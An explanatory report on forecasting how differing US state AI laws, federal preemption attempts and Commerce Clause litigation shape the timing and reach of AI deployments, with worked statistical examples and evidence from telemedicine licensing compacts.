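# Forecasting how differing state rules change where and how fast advanced AI is deployed in the United States

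## What state rules can change about an AI service

American states regulate artificial intelligence separately, so a company that wants to offer driverless taxis, a chatbot for medical questions or a new general-purpose model can face one set of requirements in one state and a different set, or none, in a neighboring state. Deployment means making an AI system available for real use by the public, a profession or a business in a given place. Forecasting deployment across states means estimating where a service will start, how soon, and how much people will use it, given what each state requires and how companies tend to react.

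State legislators introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Before quantifying the effect of any of them, a forecaster has to know how a state law can affect an AI service.

### Why so much of the law is state law

States hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. Much of the regulation that affects AI products grew out of it. States license doctors, nurses, lawyers and drivers. They also register vehicles, prosecute deceptive selling and supervise insurers, a field that Congress left largely to them in 1945. An AI product that does a licensed person's work can fall under these older laws even in a state that has never passed an AI statute. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight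 states sued OpenAI under ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

The other reason is that Congress has been slow. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" and traces this role to privacy law. At least nineteen states have adopted comprehensive privacy laws since California passed the first in 2018. Most of those laws also cover automated decisions or profiling, so they governed some AI systems before anyone drafted an AI bill. States also moved first on consumer protection, environmental law and financial oversight, and Congress sometimes standardised the rules later.

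Congress has not taken that later step for AI. Federal AI governance is mostly executive and voluntary, and the binding rules are sector-specific or set by states, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Both kinds of binding rule apply in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a diagnostic product may go on sale, and has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. A state can then add its own conditions, as Utah does by requiring people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of generative AI.

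### Two ways a state rule can fall

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Express preemption rests on explicit wording in a federal statute or regulation. Implied preemption rests on what Congress evidently intended. It can apply when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety, or when a state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs a federal goal. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly.

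Only federal law can preempt state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) explains that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against "onerous" state AI laws did not preempt any of them and could not have done so. The order directed federal officials to sue states and to look for grants they could withhold. Congress could preempt state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes one draft bill that would.

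The second threat to a state rule, the dormant Commerce Clause, requires no federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on what states may do even when Congress has not acted. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) lists the doctrine's usual three strands: a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business, burden interstate commerce excessively, or control conduct beyond its borders. Courts judge whether a burden is excessive by *Pike* balancing, named after a 1970 case about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under this test, an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

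The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Out-of-state producers sued and lost. The justices agreed unanimously that a state law does not fail merely because it has effects elsewhere, since many state laws have such effects. They split on the *Pike* burden test. Three thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against dollars, while six wanted to keep the test in some form. Challengers can still use the test, but it is harder to win on.

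Legal opinion on what this means for AI is divided, and some of it comes from people with money at stake. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, make the fullest case for a strong limit in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue mainly that some AI developers lack the options pork producers had. A farmer can decline to sell in California, but a developer that releases an open model, meaning one that anybody may download and run, cannot keep it out of New York. They add that many AI products are free, so a company has no price to raise when compliance costs go up. They also cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales outside the state. *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Badger, 2025) also describes the extraterritoriality doctrine as persisting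 after *Ross*. Andreessen Horowitz stands to gain if start-ups face fewer rules, and the American Innovators Network, which commissioned its memo from the law firm Arnold & Porter, is an advocacy group for small technology companies. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for people without a stake who reached the same view.

Several lawyers reach the opposite conclusion. Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, calls the commerce argument "legally dubious" because the state laws in dispute mostly treat local and outside firms alike, and because a judge would have to overrule a legislature's own view of what makes people safer. He says a law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would probably fail. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell made much the same point about discrimination in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could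 crumble in court* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics, which dislikes patchworks of state rules, concedes that the courts have retreated from policing them. Frazier (2026) disagrees in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that state laws that cut off national access to a technology violate a principle courts have long applied without naming it.

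Litigants' choices are perhaps better evidence than commentary. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included a Commerce Clause claim when it sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later and argued equal protection in its own complaint, although the president's order had pointed it towards the Commerce Clause. Most even-handed state AI laws will probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge, but there is real doubt about laws that reach the developers of open models.

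### User, operator or developer

For a forecast, the most important provision in a state AI law is usually the one that sets its scope. A law can apply based on where the user is, where the operator runs the service, or where the developer builds the system. The same strict requirement has very different effects in each case.

The state where a robotaxi drives decides whether it needs a permit, regardless of where the company has its offices and engineers or where the passenger lives. The company therefore can't avoid the rule by moving its head office. Enforcement is also easy, since police can see the car.

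The operator of a medical chatbot may be in a different state from the patient, and the patient's location typically determines which state's rule applies. Clinicians already generally need a licence in the state where the patient is, and Utah's 2024 AI law takes the same approach. If an AI system provides the services of a regulated occupation such as health care, whoever deploys it must disclose at the start of the conversation that the user is talking to an AI. A company in Nevada comes under that rule once a patient in Utah opens the chat, so it has to know where its users are.

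Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, point out that internet firms already sort users by location for advertising, fraud detection and pricing, and they conclude that courts should not treat the internet as borderless. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* extends this reasoning to AI. The reasoning fits a hosted chatbot well but a downloaded model badly, because the developer of a downloaded model never sees the user. Even with a chatbot, a person can get around a state's restrictions by driving across the border or disguising an internet address.

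A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and laws aimed at such models require developers to write a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. Developers do this work wherever their staff are, but a state can apply its law to companies based elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Under that wording, a developer that left New York for Texas would still need a safety protocol under New York law for as long as New Yorkers could use the model. The Colorado suit also involves an out-of-state company. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes a Nevada company with its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, contesting a Colorado law. Florida's attorney general has gone further and,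 according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?*, wants to stop OpenAI, a San Francisco company, from developing its products until a court finds them safe.

A company's move out of a state and the loss of its service there are separate events. A firm can move its headquarters out of California and keep serving all Californians under the same California rules. Relocation frees it only from laws that depend on where the company is, and many of the laws that matter for AI services don't depend on that.

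### Five things a company can do

In *Ross*, the Supreme Court said a pork producer could give all its pigs the space California requires, separate its California pork from the rest, or leave the California market. AI companies have the same three options and two more.

A company can comply only in that state, for instance by showing the AI disclosure to users in Utah and nobody else. It can comply everywhere, which costs more in some ways but avoids running two versions. It can decide not to enter the state, or withdraw from it. It can hold its trials or first launch in a state with lighter rules, a form of regulatory arbitrage that some people also call forum shopping, after the legal term for choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favour. Or it can launch without the permission the state requires, because it reads the law as not covering its product or expects weak enforcement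 or a quick change in the rules.

Suing over a state law does not by itself free a company from choosing how to respond to it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* tracks a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds on July 27, 2026, and the law took effect on August 1. The judge refused to block it, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. xAI appealed, but with the ban in force it still had to decide what to do about users in Minnesota. A lawsuit affects how long a company must live with one of the five choices, and a court order suspending the law can temporarily remove the need to choose.

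A company's options for responding to a state's rules depend on its product. A robotaxi company can get a permit in Arizona and stay out of Massachusetts. A frontier developer cannot easily write a safety protocol that covers only a model's use in New York, so complying there comes close to complying everywhere. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that the developer of an open model cannot really stay out of any state once it has released the model, though it can decide not to release it. Launching without complying is easier for a chatbot than for a fleet of cars, which police can stop on the road.

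### What exactly is being forecast

"Will this rule slow down AI in the state?" can be a question about at least three things. The first is the date of first launch, meaning when a service starts anywhere in the country. The second is availability, meaning whether the service is offered in a particular state. The third is use, meaning how much people or firms in the state use the service, whether or not the company officially offers it there.

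One rule can affect an AI service's availability, launch date and use very differently. Suppose a state bans medical chatbots from giving diagnoses and a company withdraws its product, so that it is no longer available there. The national launch date may not change, because the company can start in any of the other 49 states, unless the strict state is where its engineers, investors or best customers are. Use may hardly fall either, if residents type the same symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot. A state can also allow a service that almost nobody there wants, or that hospitals are too cautious to buy.

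Each outcome also needs a different measure. The natural measure for a launch date is the yearly launch chance, the probability that a service starts in a state during a year given that it has not started yet. Availability is a yes-or-no outcome, which researchers often compare using an odds ratio. They usually compare amounts of use before and after a rule, with other states as a comparison group.

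### Telling the effect of a rule from everything else

In a made-up example, some states pass a rule requiring clinics to have a doctor review every recommendation from an AI triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency. A survey covers 1,000 clinics in those states and 1,000 elsewhere, before the rule and again one year after it.

| Clinics using the tool | Before | A year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
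| States with the rule | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | +10 points |
| States without it | 250 (25%) | 400 (40%) | +15 points |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in states that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in states that did not. Use rose by 10 points in the states with the rule and by 15 points in the others, so it rose 5 points less than the other states' experience would lead one to expect. Someone who looked only at the states with the rule might conclude that the rule helped, perhaps by reassuring doctors, because they would not see that use was rising everywhere. Someone who looked only at the second survey, with 30% against 40%, would blame the rule for the whole 10-point gap, although the two groups were already 5 points apart in the first survey.

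An odds ratio expresses this kind of comparison as a proportion. Odds are the number of cases where something happened divided by the number where it did not. After the rule, the odds that a clinic uses the tool are 300 to 700, or 0.43, in the states with the rule and 400 to 600, or 0.67, in the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.64, where 1 would mean no difference. Clinics in the states with the rule are 25% less likely to use the tool, since 30% is three quarters of 40%, but people often misread an odds ratio of 0.64 as "36% less likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages when the outcome is rare, but the two can differ widely when it is common.

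The odds ratio of 0.64 also includes the lead that states without the rule already had. Before the rule, the odds ratio was 0.75. Dividing 0.64 by 0.75 gives 0.86, which is a difference-in-differences estimate using odds ratios.

A forecaster can use an odds ratio by multiplying it by the odds expected without the rule, then converting the result back to a percentage. With a ratio of 0.86, expected use of a service would fall from 10% of clinics to about 8.7%, or from 80% to about 77%.

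All of this assumes that, without the rule, use would have risen by the same amount in both groups of states. This is a strong assumption, because states do not pass rules at random. A legislature may act because a tool has already spread quickly or because something went wrong with it locally, and in either case the state was unusual before the rule began. California has a large AI industry and also writes some of the most closely watched AI laws, so a simple comparison could make strict rules appear to encourage early launches. Federal funding may also affect which states pass AI laws. Bullock quotes an argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with large rural populations need federal broadband grants, while California and New York can afford to lose them. If threats to withhold grants discourage AI laws mainly in poorer and more rural states, the states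 with laws will be richer and more urban, and their clinics would probably have adopted new software sooner anyway.

The usual check is to look at earlier data. If use in the made-up example had grown by 4 points in the first group and 7 in the second during the year before the rule, the 3-point gap in growth already existed, and the rule could explain only about 2 of the 5 points. A rule can also result from the launch it seems to explain, as when a state relaxes its requirements for a company that has already decided to come. Companies may also respond after a law is signed but before it takes effect, in which case the "before" survey already includes some of that response.

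Difference-in-differences fails most completely when a company responds to one state's rule by complying in every state. If the maker of the triage tool built the doctor's review into every copy it sold, clinics in all the states would change together, and the estimated effect would be near zero even though the rule had changed the product nationwide.

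## Forecasting which rules will be in force

A company planning to launch an AI service in 2027 will be subject to the laws in force on its launch date, which may differ from those already signed. State legislatures have postponed and rewritten AI statutes, judges have blocked a few, and Congress has considered preempting whole groups of them. Forecasters therefore need to estimate which rules will apply before they estimate how companies will respond.

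### The main state laws by type

The table gives each law's start date as first enacted (for New York, as amended) and its position in early December 2026.

| Type | Law | Start date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer transparency | California SB 53 (frontier models) | January 1, 2026 | Started on time |
| | California AB 2013 (training data summaries) | January 1, 2026 | Started on time |
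| | California SB 942 (marking AI-made content) | January 1, 2026 | Legislature moved the start to August 2, 2026 |
| | New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | January 1, 2027 | Not yet started |
| Automated decisions about people | Colorado SB 24-205 | February 1, 2026 | Legislature postponed it, then replaced it |
| | Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet started |
| | Illinois HB 3773 (employment) | January 1, 2026 | Started on time |
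| | Texas HB 149 (intentional discrimination, manipulation) | January 1, 2026 | Started on time |
| | Connecticut Public Act 26-15, employer rules | October 1, 2026 | Started on time |
| Chatbots and image tools | California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | January 1, 2026 | Started on time |
| | Minnesota ban on nude-image tools | August 1, 2026 | Started on time; xAI appealed |
| | Colorado HB 26-1263 (chatbots) | January 1, 2027 | Not yet started |
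| | Connecticut Public Act 26-15, companion chatbots | January 1, 2027 | Not yet started |
| Health care | Utah disclosure rule for regulated occupations | May 1, 2024 | Started on time |
| | Colorado HB 26-1195 (psychotherapy) | August 12, 2026 | Started on time |
| | Colorado HB 26-1139 (health insurance decisions) | January 1, 2027 | Not yet started |
| Elections | California AB 2839 (deceptive campaign content) | September 17, 2024 | Judge blocked most of it within weeks |
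| | California AB 2655 (duties on large platforms) | January 1, 2025 | Judge struck it down in August 2025 |

The text of the act is the safest source for a date. Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets January 1, 2027, and National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gives the dates of the state's three other new AI laws. Even official summaries can be wrong. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) gives May 29 as the date the governor signed the chatbot law, but a web page from the same office, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives July 1. Connecticut's dates come from Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, which wrongly lists impact assessments among the duties in Colorado's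 new act, so those dates should be checked against the Connecticut statute.

Illinois, like California and New York, now has a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three that requires outside audits. Virginia has only told officials to study the idea of independent auditors.

Laws on automated decisions cover tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In Connecticut, an employer can no longer defend a discrimination claim by pointing to an automated system, and layoff notices must disclose whether AI was a reason. Colorado's chatbot law requires operators to estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI and follow a protocol when someone mentions suicide. It also bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, which affects anyone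 selling medical or legal chatbots.

In health care, Illinois has restricted AI in therapy since 2025, and Colorado now has its own psychotherapy law. Colorado's SB 26-189 mostly exempts health care. It does not apply to medical devices under Food and Drug Administration oversight, or to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. But a health-care provider gets the exemption only if it is "operating from a location within Colorado". A telemedicine company in another state that uses an automated triage tool would therefore have to meet the act's main duties, even if a Denver clinic treating the same patients with such a tool would not. This provision favours local providers over outside ones, so it is an obvious target for a Commerce Clause suit.

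State laws on AI in elections have done worst in court. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-altered campaign material, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of it on free speech grounds about two weeks after the governor signed it. The same judge later struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Existing federal statutes can therefore preempt new state AI laws without further action by Congress.

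Five of the laws in the table start on January 1, 2027, three of them in Colorado, which will make their effects hard to separate. If Colorado clinics or lenders change their use of AI that year, a difference-in-differences estimate will not show which Colorado law was responsible.

### How Colorado's law changed before it applied

In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disfavour people because of traits such as race or age. Companies also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact.

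Governor Jared Polis worried about what the Colorado AI Act would cost businesses and state and local government, and in August 2025 he called a special session of the legislature. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so they moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Polis then convened a group of industry, business and consumer representatives, which proposed a replacement for the law in March 2026.

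xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the law forced the company to redesign its product around Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department moved to join on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law. xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the judge agreed on April 27. Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm.

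Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Instead, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

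The new act does not ease the rules for every company. It has no exemption for small businesses, and it drops the earlier protection for companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. The law firm Davis Polk says a decision now needs only to "relate to" someone's access to a job, home or loan, a lower bar than in 2024.

The dates suggest that the federal lawsuit did not cause Colorado to abandon its 2024 act. Polis had wanted changes since at least the previous summer, and the replacement proposal came out weeks before xAI sued. The suit may have hurried legislators, and it removed any risk that the old law would apply for a few months before the replacement took effect. A forecaster who treated Colorado as proof that federal suits make states back down would overestimate how often other states will do so.

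The remaining uncertainty is about the rules that fill in the act's details. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The act requires him to adopt the rules by January 1. Davis Polk says the start date depends on his finishing them, but the act's section on effective dates contains no such condition. If the rules come late, companies will probably have to follow the statute without them.

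In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The October draft kept the January 1 start date. Weiser's office promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding. He also objected to a presumption that an automated output influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw it and reached the same result. Under that presumption, a loan officer's decision that independently agreed with a credit score would fall under the act unless the lender could rebut the presumption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

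Enforcement will probably start slowly whatever the final text. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and fines can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before bringing a case, so an ordinary violation cannot lead to one before March 2027. The legislature's budget for the act assumes 0.4 of a full-time post. Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed Attorney General Weiser, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and she can drop his promise of leniency.

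### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates from both parties objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to vague drafting and the convoluted workarounds needed to fit the Senate's budget rules. The vote exaggerates senators' opposition to preemption, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once the deal behind it had collapsed.

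Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that in December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. The order does not itself displace any state law, but it calls for lawsuits by a Justice Department task force that has no other job, and it puts part of a federal broadband fund at risk.

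The Federal Trade Commission tried another route on July 1, 2026, when it sought comments on a policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as impliedly preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is neither a statute nor a binding regulation, so a company that relied on it to ignore a state law would be taking a considerable risk. Colorado had also already repealed the law that the statement used as its main example, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

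Bills in Congress carry more weight. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, where development means what a developer does before deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed California's training-data law and part of its content-marking law as preempted, and described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

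The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws, although the summary names the three existing frontier laws as targets. In a revised summary on November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stand.

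| Proposal | Laws it would displace | Laws it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025), ten years | Most state laws aimed at AI | Laws that apply to AI and everything else alike |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026), three years | The three frontier laws, California AB 2013, part of SB 942 | Rules on deployment and use, including chatbot laws; general laws |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The three frontier laws | Rules for deployers and users; child protection; state purchasing; general laws |
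| "Floor" version (November 2026) | Weaker state rules on the same three subjects | Stricter state rules, and everything the July bill spares |

Colorado's SB 26-189 would largely remain in force under every proposal except the moratorium, because most of its duties fall on the companies that use automated tools. The June draft might reach one part of it, the developer's duty to document a system's training data and limits. Chatbot and health care rules would mostly remain in force too. A forecaster can therefore give these bills little weight when working on a medical chatbot, but has to take them seriously when working on safety requirements for a new frontier model.

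The November 2026 midterms changed who will write the next version of the FRONTIER Act, because Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress in January, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the current bill since its referral to committee in July, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless members pass it first. The sponsors can reintroduce it, but the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and President Trump can veto a bill that leaves strict state laws alone. Because any compromise has to satisfy both sides, a broad ban on state AI laws is very unlikely, and the main possibility is a narrow federal standard for frontier developers.

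### What forecasters expect on preemption

Most commentators have been sceptical. In late 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, the research group for which Bullock writes, thought the chance for a deal at that time would most likely come to nothing, and it was right about the defence bill. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. Leicht argued early in the year, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, that the best time to pass AI legislation would be just after the midterms, before primary campaigns begin. Smith expects the patchwork to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

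Two pushes for preemption have ended since 2025, and both failed. The rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next push a (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%, chance of success. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, the figure falls to 20%. The chance is probably lower because control of Congress and the White House is divided, though not much lower because Trahan and Obernolte are cooperating across parties. A reasonable estimate is about a 15% chance that Congress will preempt some state frontier laws by the end of 2027, and perhaps a 2% chance that it will pass a law overriding state rules on chatbots or automated decisions.

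### From a list of laws to a set of probabilities

The forecaster first lists the state laws that would affect the service in question, in a table like the one above. The forecaster then calculates a base rate for how often enacted AI laws start on their original dates with their text unchanged and no court order blocking them. Of the thirteen laws in the table above that have reached their original start dates, nine (69%) started this way.

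With only thirteen cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 42% to 87%. Even that assumes a random sample, but these are prominent laws, which attract lawsuits and lobbyists. The share that starts on time is probably higher among the 280 AI bills that states enacted in 2026, many of which are minor.

Legislatures postponed two of the thirteen laws, Colorado's SB 24-205 and California's SB 942, and judges blocked two others. Both postponed laws had more than a year between signature and start. Only two other laws had that long a wait, and none of the nine with a shorter one was postponed. A long delay gives opponents another legislative session to ask for changes. Both blocked laws restricted political speech. So a forecaster should start well below the 69% average for a law with a distant start date or one that regulates what people may say, and well above it for a disclosure rule that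 begins within a few months.

Each law then gets a separate chance for each threat. Take Colorado's SB 26-189 up to the end of 2027:

| Threat | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement before January 1 | 1% | Would take a special session in December |
| Amendment of the main duties in 2027 | 30% | Legislators changed this law in 2025 and 2026, but passed the latest version almost unanimously |
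| Court order blocking the act | 5% | The new text removes the duties xAI attacked most |
| Federal preemption of the main duties | 2% | The current bills spare rules on deployers |

These figures are judgements, and each one assumes that the law has survived the threats listed above it. The chance that the act avoids all four threats is 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 65%. Leaving out the amendment row gives about a 92% chance that some version of the act, amended or not, applies throughout 2027. A company deciding whether to prepare for Colorado at all needs the 92% figure, while one designing a particular notice for rejected applicants needs the 65% figure.

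Multiplying probabilities works for threats to one law, but it can give badly wrong results across several laws when one event could displace them all. If Congress has a 15% chance of displacing the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws in a single bill, the chance of losing all three is about 15%. Treating the three losses as independent would give 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%. A safer method is to forecast deployment twice, once assuming Congress passes the bill and once assuming it does not, and weight the results by 15% and 85%.

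The formal start date also needs adjusting for enforcement. Colorado's 2024 act still had a June 30 start date when the judge suspended it in April 2026, but from that day companies had little reason to spend money on complying. Under the new act, duties begin in January, but there may be no ordinary enforcement case before March. Careful companies will comply from January, while a start-up willing to take risks may treat January as the start of a grace period.

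## Telemedicine: what licensing rules did to use across state lines

A forecaster who knows which rules will be in force still has to estimate how much they will change what people do. AI services are too new to provide many completed cases, so that estimate has to rely on older services whose rules varied by state. Telemedicine (care by phone or video) has one of the fullest records. States restricted it across their borders for years. Nearly all relaxed those restrictions in 2020, and many later restored them at different times. Insurance claims show how many patients saw out-of-state doctors at each stage.

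### The licensing rule and how states have eased it

A doctor normally needs a licence that covers the state where the patient is. A Philadelphia cardiologist licensed only in Pennsylvania can therefore treat a New Jersey resident who drives to the office, but can't treat the same person by video at home in New Jersey.

Traditionally, a doctor who wanted to treat patients in several states applied to each state's medical board separately. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, a physician licensed in one member state pays $700 upfront and can then get licences from other members through a faster application, according to Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons in *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*. States began joining in 2015, and the compact started operating in 2017. By August 2023 it covered 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam,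 but not New York or California.

Nurses have a different kind of compact, under which one licence is valid in every member state. Some states have gone further with universal recognition, accepting a licence from any other state if the holder's qualifications are similar.

The largest change was temporary. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every state issued a waiver that let doctors without a local licence treat its residents (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits*, 2022). Many of the waivers began to lapse by mid-2021, but Florida and Arizona passed permanent laws that made out-of-state telemedicine easier.

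### Easing the rule before the pandemic

Before 2020 the compact eased the licensing rule while demand for telemedicine was low and fairly steady, so data from those years come closest to isolating the effect of easing a rule. *Permissive Telehealth State Licensure Policies Are Associated with Increased Telehealth Utilization* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2025) uses a 5% sample of people who qualified by age for traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, covering 1.7 million people and 141 million outpatient encounters from 2018 to 2022. Before the pandemic, the odds of an out-of-state telehealth visit were 2.24 times as high in compact states as elsewhere, after adjustment for patients' characteristics and the month of the visit. The odds of an in-state telehealth visit were about the same in both groups, with a ratio of 0.98. The compact should affect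 only visits that cross a border, whereas a stronger general preference for telehealth in its member states would have raised in-state use too.

The odds ratio of 2.24 in *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) applied to a very small share of visits. The paper cites an estimate that out-of-state telehealth made up about 0.1% of ordinary medical visits in 2019. Multiplying the odds by 2.24 would raise that share to about 0.22%, or roughly one extra out-of-state telehealth visit in every 800 visits.

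Deyo and colleagues followed 145,012 physicians who had a single practice location in 2014 and recorded every location they had added by 2020. They used a version of difference-in-differences that allows for states joining the compact in different years. Physicians whose home state was in the compact each gained about 0.03 to 0.05 more out-of-state practices, or three to five per 100 doctors. The abstract describes the effect as a 3% increase in out-of-state practices, but the results section gives 3.15% for practices of all kinds, so neither percentage can be used directly in a forecast. The researchers trust only the direction of the effect and its statistical significance, because their sample left out so many doctors.

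Most of the growth came from states that joined in 2017 and 2018. Doctors far from a state border responded more than doctors near one, which surprised the researchers. Their explanation is that many border doctors had already paid for a second licence.

A compact can also move patients from some doctors to others. Zhou, Li and Burtch, in *Healthcare across Boundaries*, tracked almost 140,000 doctors from 2013 to 2018. After a state joined, Medicare payments rose by 1.9% for its urban physicians and fell by 5.6% for its rural ones. Only the urban doctors became more likely to get extra licences. Rural hospitals lost 3.2% of their patients a year and 4.6% of their revenue, although their pneumonia deaths also fell. These results need some caution because Zhou and colleagues count from a state's entry, beginning in 2015, but the compact did not operate until 2017, so new compact licences cannot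 explain any changes before then.

Easing a licensing rule can also have little effect. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Nurse Licensure Compact's Effect on Telemedicine Usage* (2023) uses 2019 insurance claims to compare states inside and outside the nurse compact. Member states had a slightly higher share of telemedicine from out-of-state providers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. The null result is more credible because their centre, which argues that state licensing limits patients' access to care, would have hoped for a clear effect. A likely reason for the small difference is that nurses often work with a doctor, who still needs a licence in the patient's state.

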